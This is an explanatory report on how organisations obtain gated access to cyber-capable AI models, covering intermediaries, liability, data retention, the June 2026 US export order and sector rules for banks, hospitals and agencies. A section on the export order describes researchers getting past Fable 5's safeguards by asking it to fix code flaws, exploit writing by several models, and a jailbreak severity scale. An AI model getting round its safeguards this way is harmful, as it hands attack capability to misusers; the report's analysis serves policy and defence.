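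A hospital could buy a managed service from a testing firm that has Red Team Access. The hospital signs an authorisation that states which systems may be tested and when. The firm's testers then direct the model, which suggests five possible flaws. The testers try to exploit each one and find that two are false alarms. The most serious of the other three lets one patient open another patient's appointments. Their report describes the three real flaws and how to fix them.

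The hospital could instead buy a constrained product, such as a code scanner from a software company with Defense Access. A hospital programmer connects the code and starts the scan. The company's program writes the prompts, and the hospital receives a list of flaws with suggested patches. The list may include the two false alarms, and the programmer can't ask the model to prove that a flaw is real.

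An unconstrained product would let the programmer ask for that proof in a chat window. Anyone who took over the programmer's account could then ask the model for exploits too, even if the software company kept its API key safe.

| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product (not yet open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credential | Testing firm | Software company | Software company |
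| Who writes the prompts | The firm's testers | The company's program | Hospital staff |
| Who sees the raw output | The firm's testers | The company, if anyone | Hospital staff |
| Who reviews the result | The firm's testers, before delivery | Hospital programmers, unless the company also offers a review | Hospital staff |
| Who answers to the hospital for errors | Testing firm | Software company, within its contract | Software company, though probably for less, since the hospital directs the model |

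The hospital could also apply for Defense Access itself. It would then hold the credential and need staff who could use the model well.

Suppose the hospital chooses a scanner that runs on an OpenAI model, and a suggested patch shuts down the booking system for a day, at a cost of $200,000. The hospital would normally claim the money from the software company, which it has a contract with, and the company would be unlikely to recover it from OpenAI. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the API customer, here the software company, is "solely responsible" for judging whether an output is accurate and suitable. Even if OpenAI were at fault, its liability would usually be capped at what the company had paid it over the past 12 months. If that was $40,000, the company would bear at least $160,000 of the loss.

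If the hospital sued OpenAI directly, the company would have to indemnify OpenAI, because the claim concerns the company's application. The agreement's cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A special partner agreement could change this, but under the standard terms the intermediary carries nearly all the risk of a bad result and has to include that risk in its price.

The hospital should also ask where its data goes. Anthropic's exemption from data retention covers only internal use. With a managed service or a constrained product, Anthropic may therefore keep the hospital's code and a list of its unfixed flaws by default, even though the hospital has no contract with Anthropic.

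OpenAI's agreement also forbids a customer to process protected health information unless that customer has signed a Healthcare Addendum. Here the customer is the intermediary, so an addendum the hospital signed for its own account wouldn't be enough. The simplest solution is to test a copy of the system filled with invented patients.

### Who owns the result?

The intermediary has a limited right to use the model, which it can't sell or lend, but it owns what the model produces. In the Services Agreement, OpenAI assigns to the customer "all OpenAI's right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same wording in August 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms also give customers ownership of their outputs, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas.

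The words "if any" matter because OpenAI can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, and some courts may not recognise copyright in a patch that no human wrote. A report that testers wrote themselves, based on the model's findings, is more likely to be protected. Owning a patch doesn't make it exclusive either, as OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output.

Anthropic assigns its rights "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms. An intermediary that sold results without approval might therefore not fully own them, which gives the hospital another reason to ask for proof of approval.

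The hospital's rights to the report depend on its contract with the intermediary firm. The firm could transfer ownership of the whole report or only license the hospital to use it internally. If the firm wants to warn other clients about the same flaw, it should keep the right to reuse the technical details and agree with the hospital on what stays secret.

Some restrictions also cover how customers use the output. OpenAI's customers may not use it to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions, and may not let their end users do so. Intermediaries therefore need a similar ban in their own contracts. Anthropic's terms, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product or to resell them without approval.

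These bans will hardly affect a hospital that wants to repair its booking system. They matter more to a security company that also trains its own AI, because thousands of verified findings would be valuable training data.

The bans are contract terms, so they normally bind only those who agreed to them. If the hospital lawfully passed its report to a university researcher, the researcher wouldn't have promised OpenAI anything. OpenAI could complain to the intermediary, but it would need some other legal basis to stop the researcher.

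The providers take on some of the copyright risk. OpenAI's *Service Terms* indemnify API customers against claims that using or distributing an output infringes a third party's intellectual property. This doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known about the infringement, or ignored the relevant safety features. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, offered a similar indemnity but excluded claims arising from the customer's own changes to an output. Under such a clause, testers who rewrote a patch to make it safer could lose protection for the parts they changed.

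A partnership with Anthropic doesn't by itself give a firm the right to sell results from Anthropic's models. The *Claude Partner Network Agreement* lets members of Anthropic's general partner network display its trademarks, but not make promises about the network on its behalf. Membership also doesn't authorise them to "access, use, resell or sublicense" Anthropic's services, so an Anthropic logo on a security firm's website doesn't mean the firm may use Mythos for its clients.

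### Ordinary API products and cloud resale

OpenAI's Services Agreement lets firms use ordinary models to serve customers by default. The maker of the lease tool described earlier needs no further approval, even if tenants can type whatever they like, because the model's standard safeguards also apply to tenants' requests. A gated model has looser safeguards, so the intermediary's product has to be designed to prevent some of the misuse that standard safeguards would block. The provider therefore wants to inspect the design before giving permission.

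In cloud resale, by contrast, the end customer gets the model itself. If the hospital bought Claude through Google Cloud, it would have its own account and write its own prompts. Under Anthropic's terms, the hospital would pay the cloud company, and Anthropic wouldn't be responsible for the cloud company's services. Anthropic's terms for purchases through the reseller Carahsoft still bind the customer to Anthropic's usage policy. The reseller takes the order but doesn't review the model's answers.

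Anthropic also combines the two. Customers of some outside platforms that run on Claude can link their accounts to the Verification Portal and apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves. The hospital's programmers could then prompt a less restricted model inside another company's software, because Anthropic would have vetted the hospital. This is probably the closest legitimate substitute for unconstrained products until Anthropic opens applications for them.

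### Sharing what the model found

Confidentiality terms can stop the owner of a finding from sharing it. According to The Next Web, Glasswing's partners at first reported their discoveries to Anthropic but couldn't warn defenders outside the programme. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attacks.

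Anthropic changed the policy on 18 May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Partners could now share findings with others who might have the same weaknesses, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) adds that they could also share tools and code they had developed with Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). The partners had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had included it in their agreements.

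The partners had good reasons to ask for secrecy. A bank doesn't want outsiders to know about its unpatched flaws, and publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. But secrecy is hard to defend once a patch exists, or when thousands of other organisations run the same software, because the partners could then protect far more people by disclosing the flaw.

Permission to share tools may help small organisations more than permission to share findings. A partner could use Mythos to write a program that detects a particular flaw, then give the program away. If the program doesn't call Mythos when it runs, a hospital can use it without an account, an approved intermediary or any data retention by Anthropic.

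### Anthropic's own constrained product

Claude Security works like a constrained product in which Anthropic is both the provider and the intermediary. It was in public beta in August, when Anthropic moved its scans to Mythos 5. An administrator on the Enterprise plan turns it on, and a user picks a code repository to scan. For each flaw, the user receives a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (a standard list of software weakness types), ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. Customers pay only for the tokens the scan uses.

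The user can then make the repair in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but only with the models the organisation already has. The scan doesn't give anyone access to Mythos elsewhere, and a person must approve every patch.

The strongest model finds the flaw, but a more restricted one may have to help repair it. If a hospital programmer doubts a finding and asks for an exploit to confirm it, the filters will probably block the request. The programmer then has to rely on the confidence rating and read the code. A testing firm could settle the question by exploiting the flaw, though this would take longer and probably cost more. The hospital could reasonably scan all its code with a product and pay testers to examine the most worrying results.

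Anthropic describes Claude Security as a way to scan "code you own" but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks who owns the code. An Enterprise customer is at least easier to trace than an anonymous user.

### What customers can buy

Claude Security is the clearest example of a product that customers can already use. OpenAI describes several of its partners' offerings in the present tense but gives no prices or launch dates, so its descriptions don't establish that customers can buy them today.

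| Offering | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Scans code and suggests patches | Available to Enterprise customers in public beta since at least August |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Cloud Security Risk Triage | Assesses risks in cloud systems and advises on repairs | Described as using OpenAI's models; sale not confirmed |
| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Frontier AI Exposure Analysis | Finds exposed systems and tests whether an attacker could exploit them | Described as using OpenAI's models; sale not confirmed |
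| Sophos Managed Risk | Checks whether an attack would work and gives evidence; analysts review the repairs | Described as using OpenAI's models; sale not confirmed |
| Accenture's cybersecurity services | Would combine OpenAI's models with Accenture's managed services | Announced in August as a plan |

Product names can mislead because a company may add a new model to a product it already sells. A customer who buys Sophos Managed Risk should ask whether the OpenAI features come with the subscription and whether they run on Blue or Red.

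Some plans have advanced within months. In June, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reported that Darktrace wanted to use OpenAI's models to explain how an incident might affect a customer's business. OpenAI now says Darktrace does this. Cisco was "exploring" how to integrate the models in August and has since begun testing them in its scanners.

Anthropic's partners started later with Mythos. In August, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was "coming soon" to their tools and invited other firms to register their interest through *Build on Claude Mythos 5*. Many partners had already built security products on the less capable Claude Opus, so a product advertised as using Claude may not run on Mythos. Anthropic has accepted formal applications since the October expansion, but its guide doesn't list approved offerings, so a hospital can't use it to check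 a seller's claim.

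## What say do governments have in who gets access?

A government order can cut off a hospital that buys code scans from an approved firm, even if the hospital, the firm and the provider all keep to their contracts. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and the models became unavailable to everyone, including Americans.

### From the order to its withdrawal

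Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday evening it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers but left its other models available.

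Some organisations, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). GovConWire cites a report that the order also stopped parts of the US government's own National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos on its networks, from using Mythos 5.

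On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained barred.

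The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if the main fear is that a hostile intelligence service will use the model, because a government can vouch for 100 known organisations more easily than for the general public.

The licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a third letter, under which a licence was "no longer required" even for deemed exports (releases to foreigners in the United States). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

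The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial. The licence requirement was gone, but Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for the approved American organisations and was still working with the government to readmit the rest of Glasswing, including its foreign members.

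### Why Anthropic couldn't check nationality

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An ordinary account shows an email address, a payment card and the user's approximate location. None of these reveals citizenship, since a Canadian may live in Texas.

An ID check wouldn't have solved the problem quickly. Anthropic accepts driving licences as ID for its gated programme, but many don't show the holder's nationality. A foreign passport does, though it may not show whether the holder has permanent residence in the United States, which would exempt them from the order.

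The restriction was even harder to apply to business customers, because an API key identifies a company, not the person using it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that the restriction could cover foreign staff who used a barred model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. It advised companies to look for software that might switch to the newest model automatically.

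A hypothetical American software company has 200 programmers, 12 of them foreigners on temporary visas. Under the first letter, Anthropic could have served the company only if something reliably kept those 12 from using the model. Under the second letter, all 200 could use Mythos 5 if the company was on the list; otherwise none could. The government had made access depend on whether the organisation was listed, which Anthropic could check, instead of on each person's immigration status.

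### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require licences for some exports of goods, software and technology. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

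The letter to Anthropic rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter, however, required a licence for every foreigner, including those with no connection to these countries or services.

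The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. For example, if a manufacturer in Boston shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, that counts as an export to India. Once the engineer becomes a permanent resident, the manufacturer can share them without a licence.

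It is much less clear that answering a prompt releases anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.

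The government could argue that a foreign developer can extract some of a model's technology by training a rival on its answers. But copying a model this way probably shouldn't count as a release, because the regulations don't count a similar case in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. An expert can sometimes laboriously recover the source code from the object code, yet giving the object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

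Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a narrower theory, that a model's dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items may include software for cyberattacks. The theory fits a working exploit far better than a summary of a lease, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so it barred foreigners from getting either.

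The legal case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might also be the ones Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court may never decide in this case whether using a model remotely is an export.

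### Two accounts of the risk

According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, and the letter did not say what those users could do with the models.

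David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. In that account, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get round Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as making a "cyber weapon" operable. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

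Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers got past a filter but disputes how much it mattered. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws.

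If these tests are right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers, who could still use the other eight models. A stronger argument for the order than the particular flaws is that only Fable's filters kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Someone had found a gap in those filters within days of the launch, and a second gap might have been worse. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, though it knew of none for Fable 5 by the end of June.

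That argument would apply equally to any provider with a similar model, yet Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control the others. The government had also clashed with Anthropic before. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them. Some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others told Anthropic it had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was.

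Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government reversed its judgement in three days.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. It also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help a government decide when to step in, but the government would need to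 test the scores itself, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

### The government's part in approving users

OpenAI also accepted limits in June, without an export order. It released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said only that it had shared their participation with the government. That wording leaves open whether the government could reject partners, which would give it much more power than just being told who they were.

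Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow this route. After what had happened to Anthropic, a provider would be taking a risk by treating the arrangement as optional.

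Anthropic continued to involve the government after the export controls ended. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly when it launched on 1 September. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to admit more customers at home and abroad. The licence requirement had ended two months earlier, so this limit seems to have depended on cooperation between Anthropic and the government.

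The government also helped develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets biologists use Mythos with fewer restrictions on professional research. Anthropic enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government". That might mean officials reviewed each scientist, or only that they helped write the rules.

In cybersecurity, the government's clearest role is jointly reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review, but Anthropic promised this only for "current models". A bank that relies on the tier can't assume it will automatically get the next version of Mythos.

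Anthropic's current guide sets no nationality requirement for any tier. The company's concerns about local law and forced access, described earlier, may still affect foreign applicants, and the American government also has a say in whether they get Specialized Access. In October Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, "both in the US and internationally".

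For example, a Dutch power company that wants its in-house red team to test its control systems could apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. The guide mentions no government review at that level. If the work requires Specialized Access, officials of a foreign government will help assess the application, which has to describe what the team does and why the lower tier isn't enough. The company may reasonably hesitate to reveal this, even to an allied government.

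### Approval, licence and joint review

A provider needs no statute to turn down a customer. This is a private business decision, and the provider's contract usually leaves it wide discretion. Export licences are a government decision, which the US Commerce Department makes under a law that also limits what the department can demand. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications. Under the export regulations, Commerce must normally explain why it intends to refuse a licence, as far as national security allows, and the applicant can appeal within the department.

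The "is informed" letter has fewer of these protections. Kessler confirmed that the three other departments didn't have to sign off on it. The letter was also private, so customers who lost their service on Friday couldn't read it until Bloomberg published it the following Tuesday. Foreign customers couldn't apply for a licence themselves, because the letter put that duty on Anthropic.

| | Provider's approval | Export licence | Joint review for Specialized Access |
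|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The provider's contract and policies | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anthropic's programme terms; the guide cites no statute |
| Who decides | The provider | Commerce, with other departments | Anthropic, "in collaboration with the US government" |
| Reasons for a refusal | Whatever the provider chooses to give | Required, with exceptions for national security | None promised in the guide |
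| What a refused applicant can do | Apply again, if the provider allows it | Appeal within the department | Apply again after seven days |

Joint review is the hardest of these to challenge. Suppose Anthropic rejects the Dutch power company because an American official objected. The company may never learn about the objection, so it won't know whether to send Anthropic better evidence or ask its own government to raise the matter with the US government. It would also have difficulty finding a decision to appeal, because no official has formally refused anything.

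There are still good reasons to involve the government. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, which Anthropic could never discover from a business registration, and they may be unable to reveal how they know. But the power company could still be told whether Anthropic or the government refused it, and have a different official review its file, without seeing any secrets.

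Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is concerned that governments are leaving companies to judge users' intentions and guard strategic technology. Companies understand their models better than officials do, but they make money from admitting customers. Joint review by companies and officials could correct for this conflict of interest, though it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

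### Would Congress decide who may use a model?

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items already covered by the export regulations. It sets no rules for testing technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power, although Lutnick's letter assumed that BIS had it.

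Under the bill, BIS would still have to show that an AI model is a controlled item, and as of June no published rule established that. The nearest attempt before Lutnick's letter was a January 2025 rule covering model weights, which the Trump administration dropped. The bill also would not help an American testing firm that a provider has rejected, because it concerns foreigners' access and gives nobody a right to use a model.

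The June executive order is mainly about testing, but it also affects access through the choice of trusted partners. It sets up a process between the government and the developer, with no published criteria that an organisation could cite to argue for its inclusion as a partner.

Members of both parties were unhappy with this situation at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

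A published rule would take longer to write than a letter and might come too late in a real emergency. Congress could therefore allow emergency orders that expire after, say, 30 days unless the department publishes its reasons. This limit wouldn't have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days, but customers would have known from the start how long they might have to wait.

### Europe and China

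Glasswing had members outside the United States, but the list of 26 June was entirely American. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, calls this unsurprising and describes Washington's approach as volatile. The first order had cut off everyone, including cyber defenders in allied countries.

ENISA's case shows that a credential may not secure access abroad. The agency helps protect Europe from cyberattacks and would pass almost any check of identity or purpose, but it lost access because of its location. European defenders can reduce this risk by keeping a second provider ready, though another American company could receive the same kind of letter. A model whose weights they have already downloaded would keep working, but it would be less capable.

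China's draft export controls of October 2026 do not cover access through APIs. A company in Brazil could keep sending prompts to a Chinese model over the internet without a Chinese export licence, whereas Lutnick's letter treated such use as an export. The draft is closer to the older American view, under which export controls apply to technology that is handed over but not to services used remotely.

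This difference limits what Washington can achieve on its own. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that it was unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the American market that are equally dangerous and have weaker safeguards. An export control can keep foreigners from using Mythos, but it doesn't stop Americans or anyone else from using a comparable model from China.

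## What more do banks, hospitals, drug companies and public bodies need?

Even after Anthropic grants a Dutch bank Red Team Access, the bank's financial supervisor can object to the contract. Anthropic wants to know whether the bank might misuse the model or let someone steal its access, while the supervisor cares more about what happens to the bank if Anthropic leaks its data or stops serving it. Phishing-resistant sign-ins help with both concerns, but most of the evidence the bank gives Anthropic, such as a CVE credit, can't replace what the supervisor requires, such as an exit plan.

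### Banks and a supplier that can cut them off

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy, which would normally include an AI model they use through an API. A bank must list these contracts in a register and stays fully responsible for anything it outsources.

The strictest rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. A bank that uses Mythos twice a year to look for flaws in its code could probably lose the model without its customers noticing, but a bank that relies on it day and night to sort security alerts would be in trouble within hours.

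All contracts under DORA must state where the supplier processes data and how much notice each side gets before termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank, its auditors and its supervisor must also have the right to inspect the supplier. The bank needs a tested exit plan, and the supplier must keep serving the bank for a transition period while it moves elsewhere.

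That last duty conflicts with the gated programmes' terms. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, and Anthropic promises notice only "if any". OpenAI could argue that a suspension isn't a termination, but the bank would have no service either way. A large bank might negotiate better terms, such as a promise to block only the suspicious user or key. This would still let the provider stop an attack quickly.

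An export order like the one in June can stop a provider from honoring even a generous contract, so the bank's exit plan has to work with no notice. The safest approach is to use the gated model for work that can wait, such as searching for flaws, and to keep a second way of doing anything urgent.

A bank that buys results from an intermediary still has this problem. If a security firm runs a gated model for the bank, the model's provider becomes a subcontractor, and DORA requires the contract to address subcontracting of critical or important functions. The bank needs to know which model the service uses and whether the firm could keep providing it without that model.

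American banks have more flexibility. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on suppliers, which isn't binding law but describes what examiners look for. It covers planning, background checks, contracts, monitoring and termination, including audit rights and exit plans. The regulators expect more care with critical activities. If a bank lacks the power to negotiate, they say it should understand the risk and consider whether another supplier would be better.

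### How PayPal keeps vendors' keys away from its staff

A regulated firm also has to control which of its own employees can reach a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal, which employs the authors, does this. PayPal sends its requests to AI models through a gateway, a program between its own software and the models. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

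Without a gateway, each team would hold its own keys from each AI company. Keys would spread through hundreds of applications, and PayPal might be unable to link a request to the person who authorised it. The gateway changes what happens to a request:

1. An employee's program sends the request with an internal PayPal credential. It never holds the AI company's key.
2. The gateway identifies the caller and checks that person's current position in the organisation. If someone changes department, the restrictions change too.
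3. It checks whether the caller may use the requested model.
4. It obtains the AI company's credential, attaches it to the request and never returns it to the caller.
5. It checks limits on usage and spending. For some sensitive uses, it also looks for personal or payment data and can block the request, remove the data or replace it with stand-ins that PayPal can later reverse.
6. After the answer arrives, it records the cost and who made the request.

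The gateway rejects a request if it can't check access or scan for protected data, but lets requests continue if only its measuring tools fail. PayPal chose this design because access rules give no protection if they stop working during a fault.

Administrators can limit a new model to a small group and test a policy before enforcing it. A company with a 75-user limit at Anthropic could use the same controls to restrict the model to its approved team. The usage records would also help the company investigate an alert, since the provider may see only the company's credential.

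A gateway also helps with exit plans. PayPal can change the company or region behind a model in its gateway without asking hundreds of teams to rewrite their applications. PayPal also runs open-weight models itself, which their developers can't switch off remotely, but it runs them on Google's cloud and so still depends on Google. Neither measure guarantees an equally good replacement. If Anthropic suspended a bank's access to Mythos, the bank's gateway could send a penetration tester's request to another model in seconds, but that model might refuse it.

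The main danger is that an intruder who controlled the gateway could reach many models at once, whereas a thief with one stolen key usually gets one account. The gateway therefore needs stronger protection than any of the keys it replaces. PayPal's benchmark shows that the gateway adds little delay, a median of 4 milliseconds with a simulated vendor, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the gateway prevents.

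### Hospitals and patient data

Many doctors won't need gated access for clinical work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change on 7 August that reduced biology-related hand-offs to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The public model can now give more help with laboratory results, symptoms and clinical tasks. An American hospital still needs the right contract before it puts identifiable patient data into either the public or the gated model.

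Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), this contract is a business associate agreement. The supplier agrees to use the data only for permitted purposes, protect it and report breaches. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if feasible. The hospital needs the agreement even if the supplier stores only encrypted records and has no key to decrypt them, according to the US health department's guidance on cloud services.

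The contracts have to cover everyone who handles the data. Suppose a hospital hires a testing firm, and the firm's tests with a gated model expose real patient records. The hospital needs an agreement with the firm, and the firm needs one with the model's provider. The second agreement is easy to overlook because the hospital may have its own agreement with the same provider for a different account.

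HIPAA doesn't forbid a model provider from keeping patient data for 30 days, but its agreement with the hospital has to allow everything it does with the data, including searches for misuse and any human review. The provider may keep flagged conversations after the 30 days, or even after the contract ends, and must continue to protect them. Storing the data in the hospital's own cloud leaves fewer copies to protect. But the model still has to process the data to answer, so the hospital needs the agreement either way.

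Approval to use a gated model doesn't include any of this. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the company's gated models for biologists, which institutional customers can use with business associate agreements. But approval doesn't automatically turn on zero data retention, and the enterprise protections don't automatically extend to the cheaper plan for academic laboratories. A university hospital's laboratory could therefore be allowed to use the model on mouse genomes or public databases, but not on its own patients' records.

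OpenAI describes its platform as meeting "HIPAA-aligned standards". The US government doesn't certify products as HIPAA-compliant, so a hospital's lawyers should look for the signed agreement and check that it names the right service.

### Public bodies need two kinds of permission

US federal agencies normally need a security authorisation for a cloud service before they put government data on it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives agencies a shared way to assess these services. It grades each service by the harm a breach could do, and an agency can reuse an existing assessment instead of starting again. Each agency still decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

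An authorisation covers a particular service with a defined boundary, not everything a company sells. An agency that already uses a provider's ordinary models still has to check that the gated model, and the route it plans to use to access it, are inside that boundary. A model bought through Amazon may have a different status from the same model bought directly from the provider.

FedRAMP assesses whether a cloud service can protect an agency's data, while OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber assesses whether the agency should have the model. An agency could easily meet one requirement and not the other. If OpenAI rejects its application, the agency can't use the model even if the cloud service is fully authorised.

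The government version also has narrower terms than ordinary Daybreak access. OpenAI rules out resale, "proxying, embedding, customer-facing product traffic" and use by downstream third parties. A contractor that analyses malware for a ministry can't use that access to build a malware scanner to sell, even to the ministry. It would need separate approval as a Daybreak partner for that.

These limits create a problem for agencies that serve other public bodies. A state cybersecurity office might protect 200 small towns, for example. Its staff could probably use the model to examine the towns' networks if OpenAI had approved that mission. But if the office built a website where town employees could submit code to the model, it would risk breaking the ban on proxying and third-party use. The towns would instead have to wait, possibly a long time, for the office's staff to do the work.

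The ban does prevent one approval from becoming 200 unvetted ones. A better compromise would let the office offer the towns a tool that returns only patches, as OpenAI's commercial partners can for their customers. The towns deserve such a tool at least as much as those customers do.

### Why drug companies need a separate programme

The August change helped doctors more than drug developers. Fable 5 answered more everyday questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, a less capable model. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The model released in September kept this restriction for research and development.

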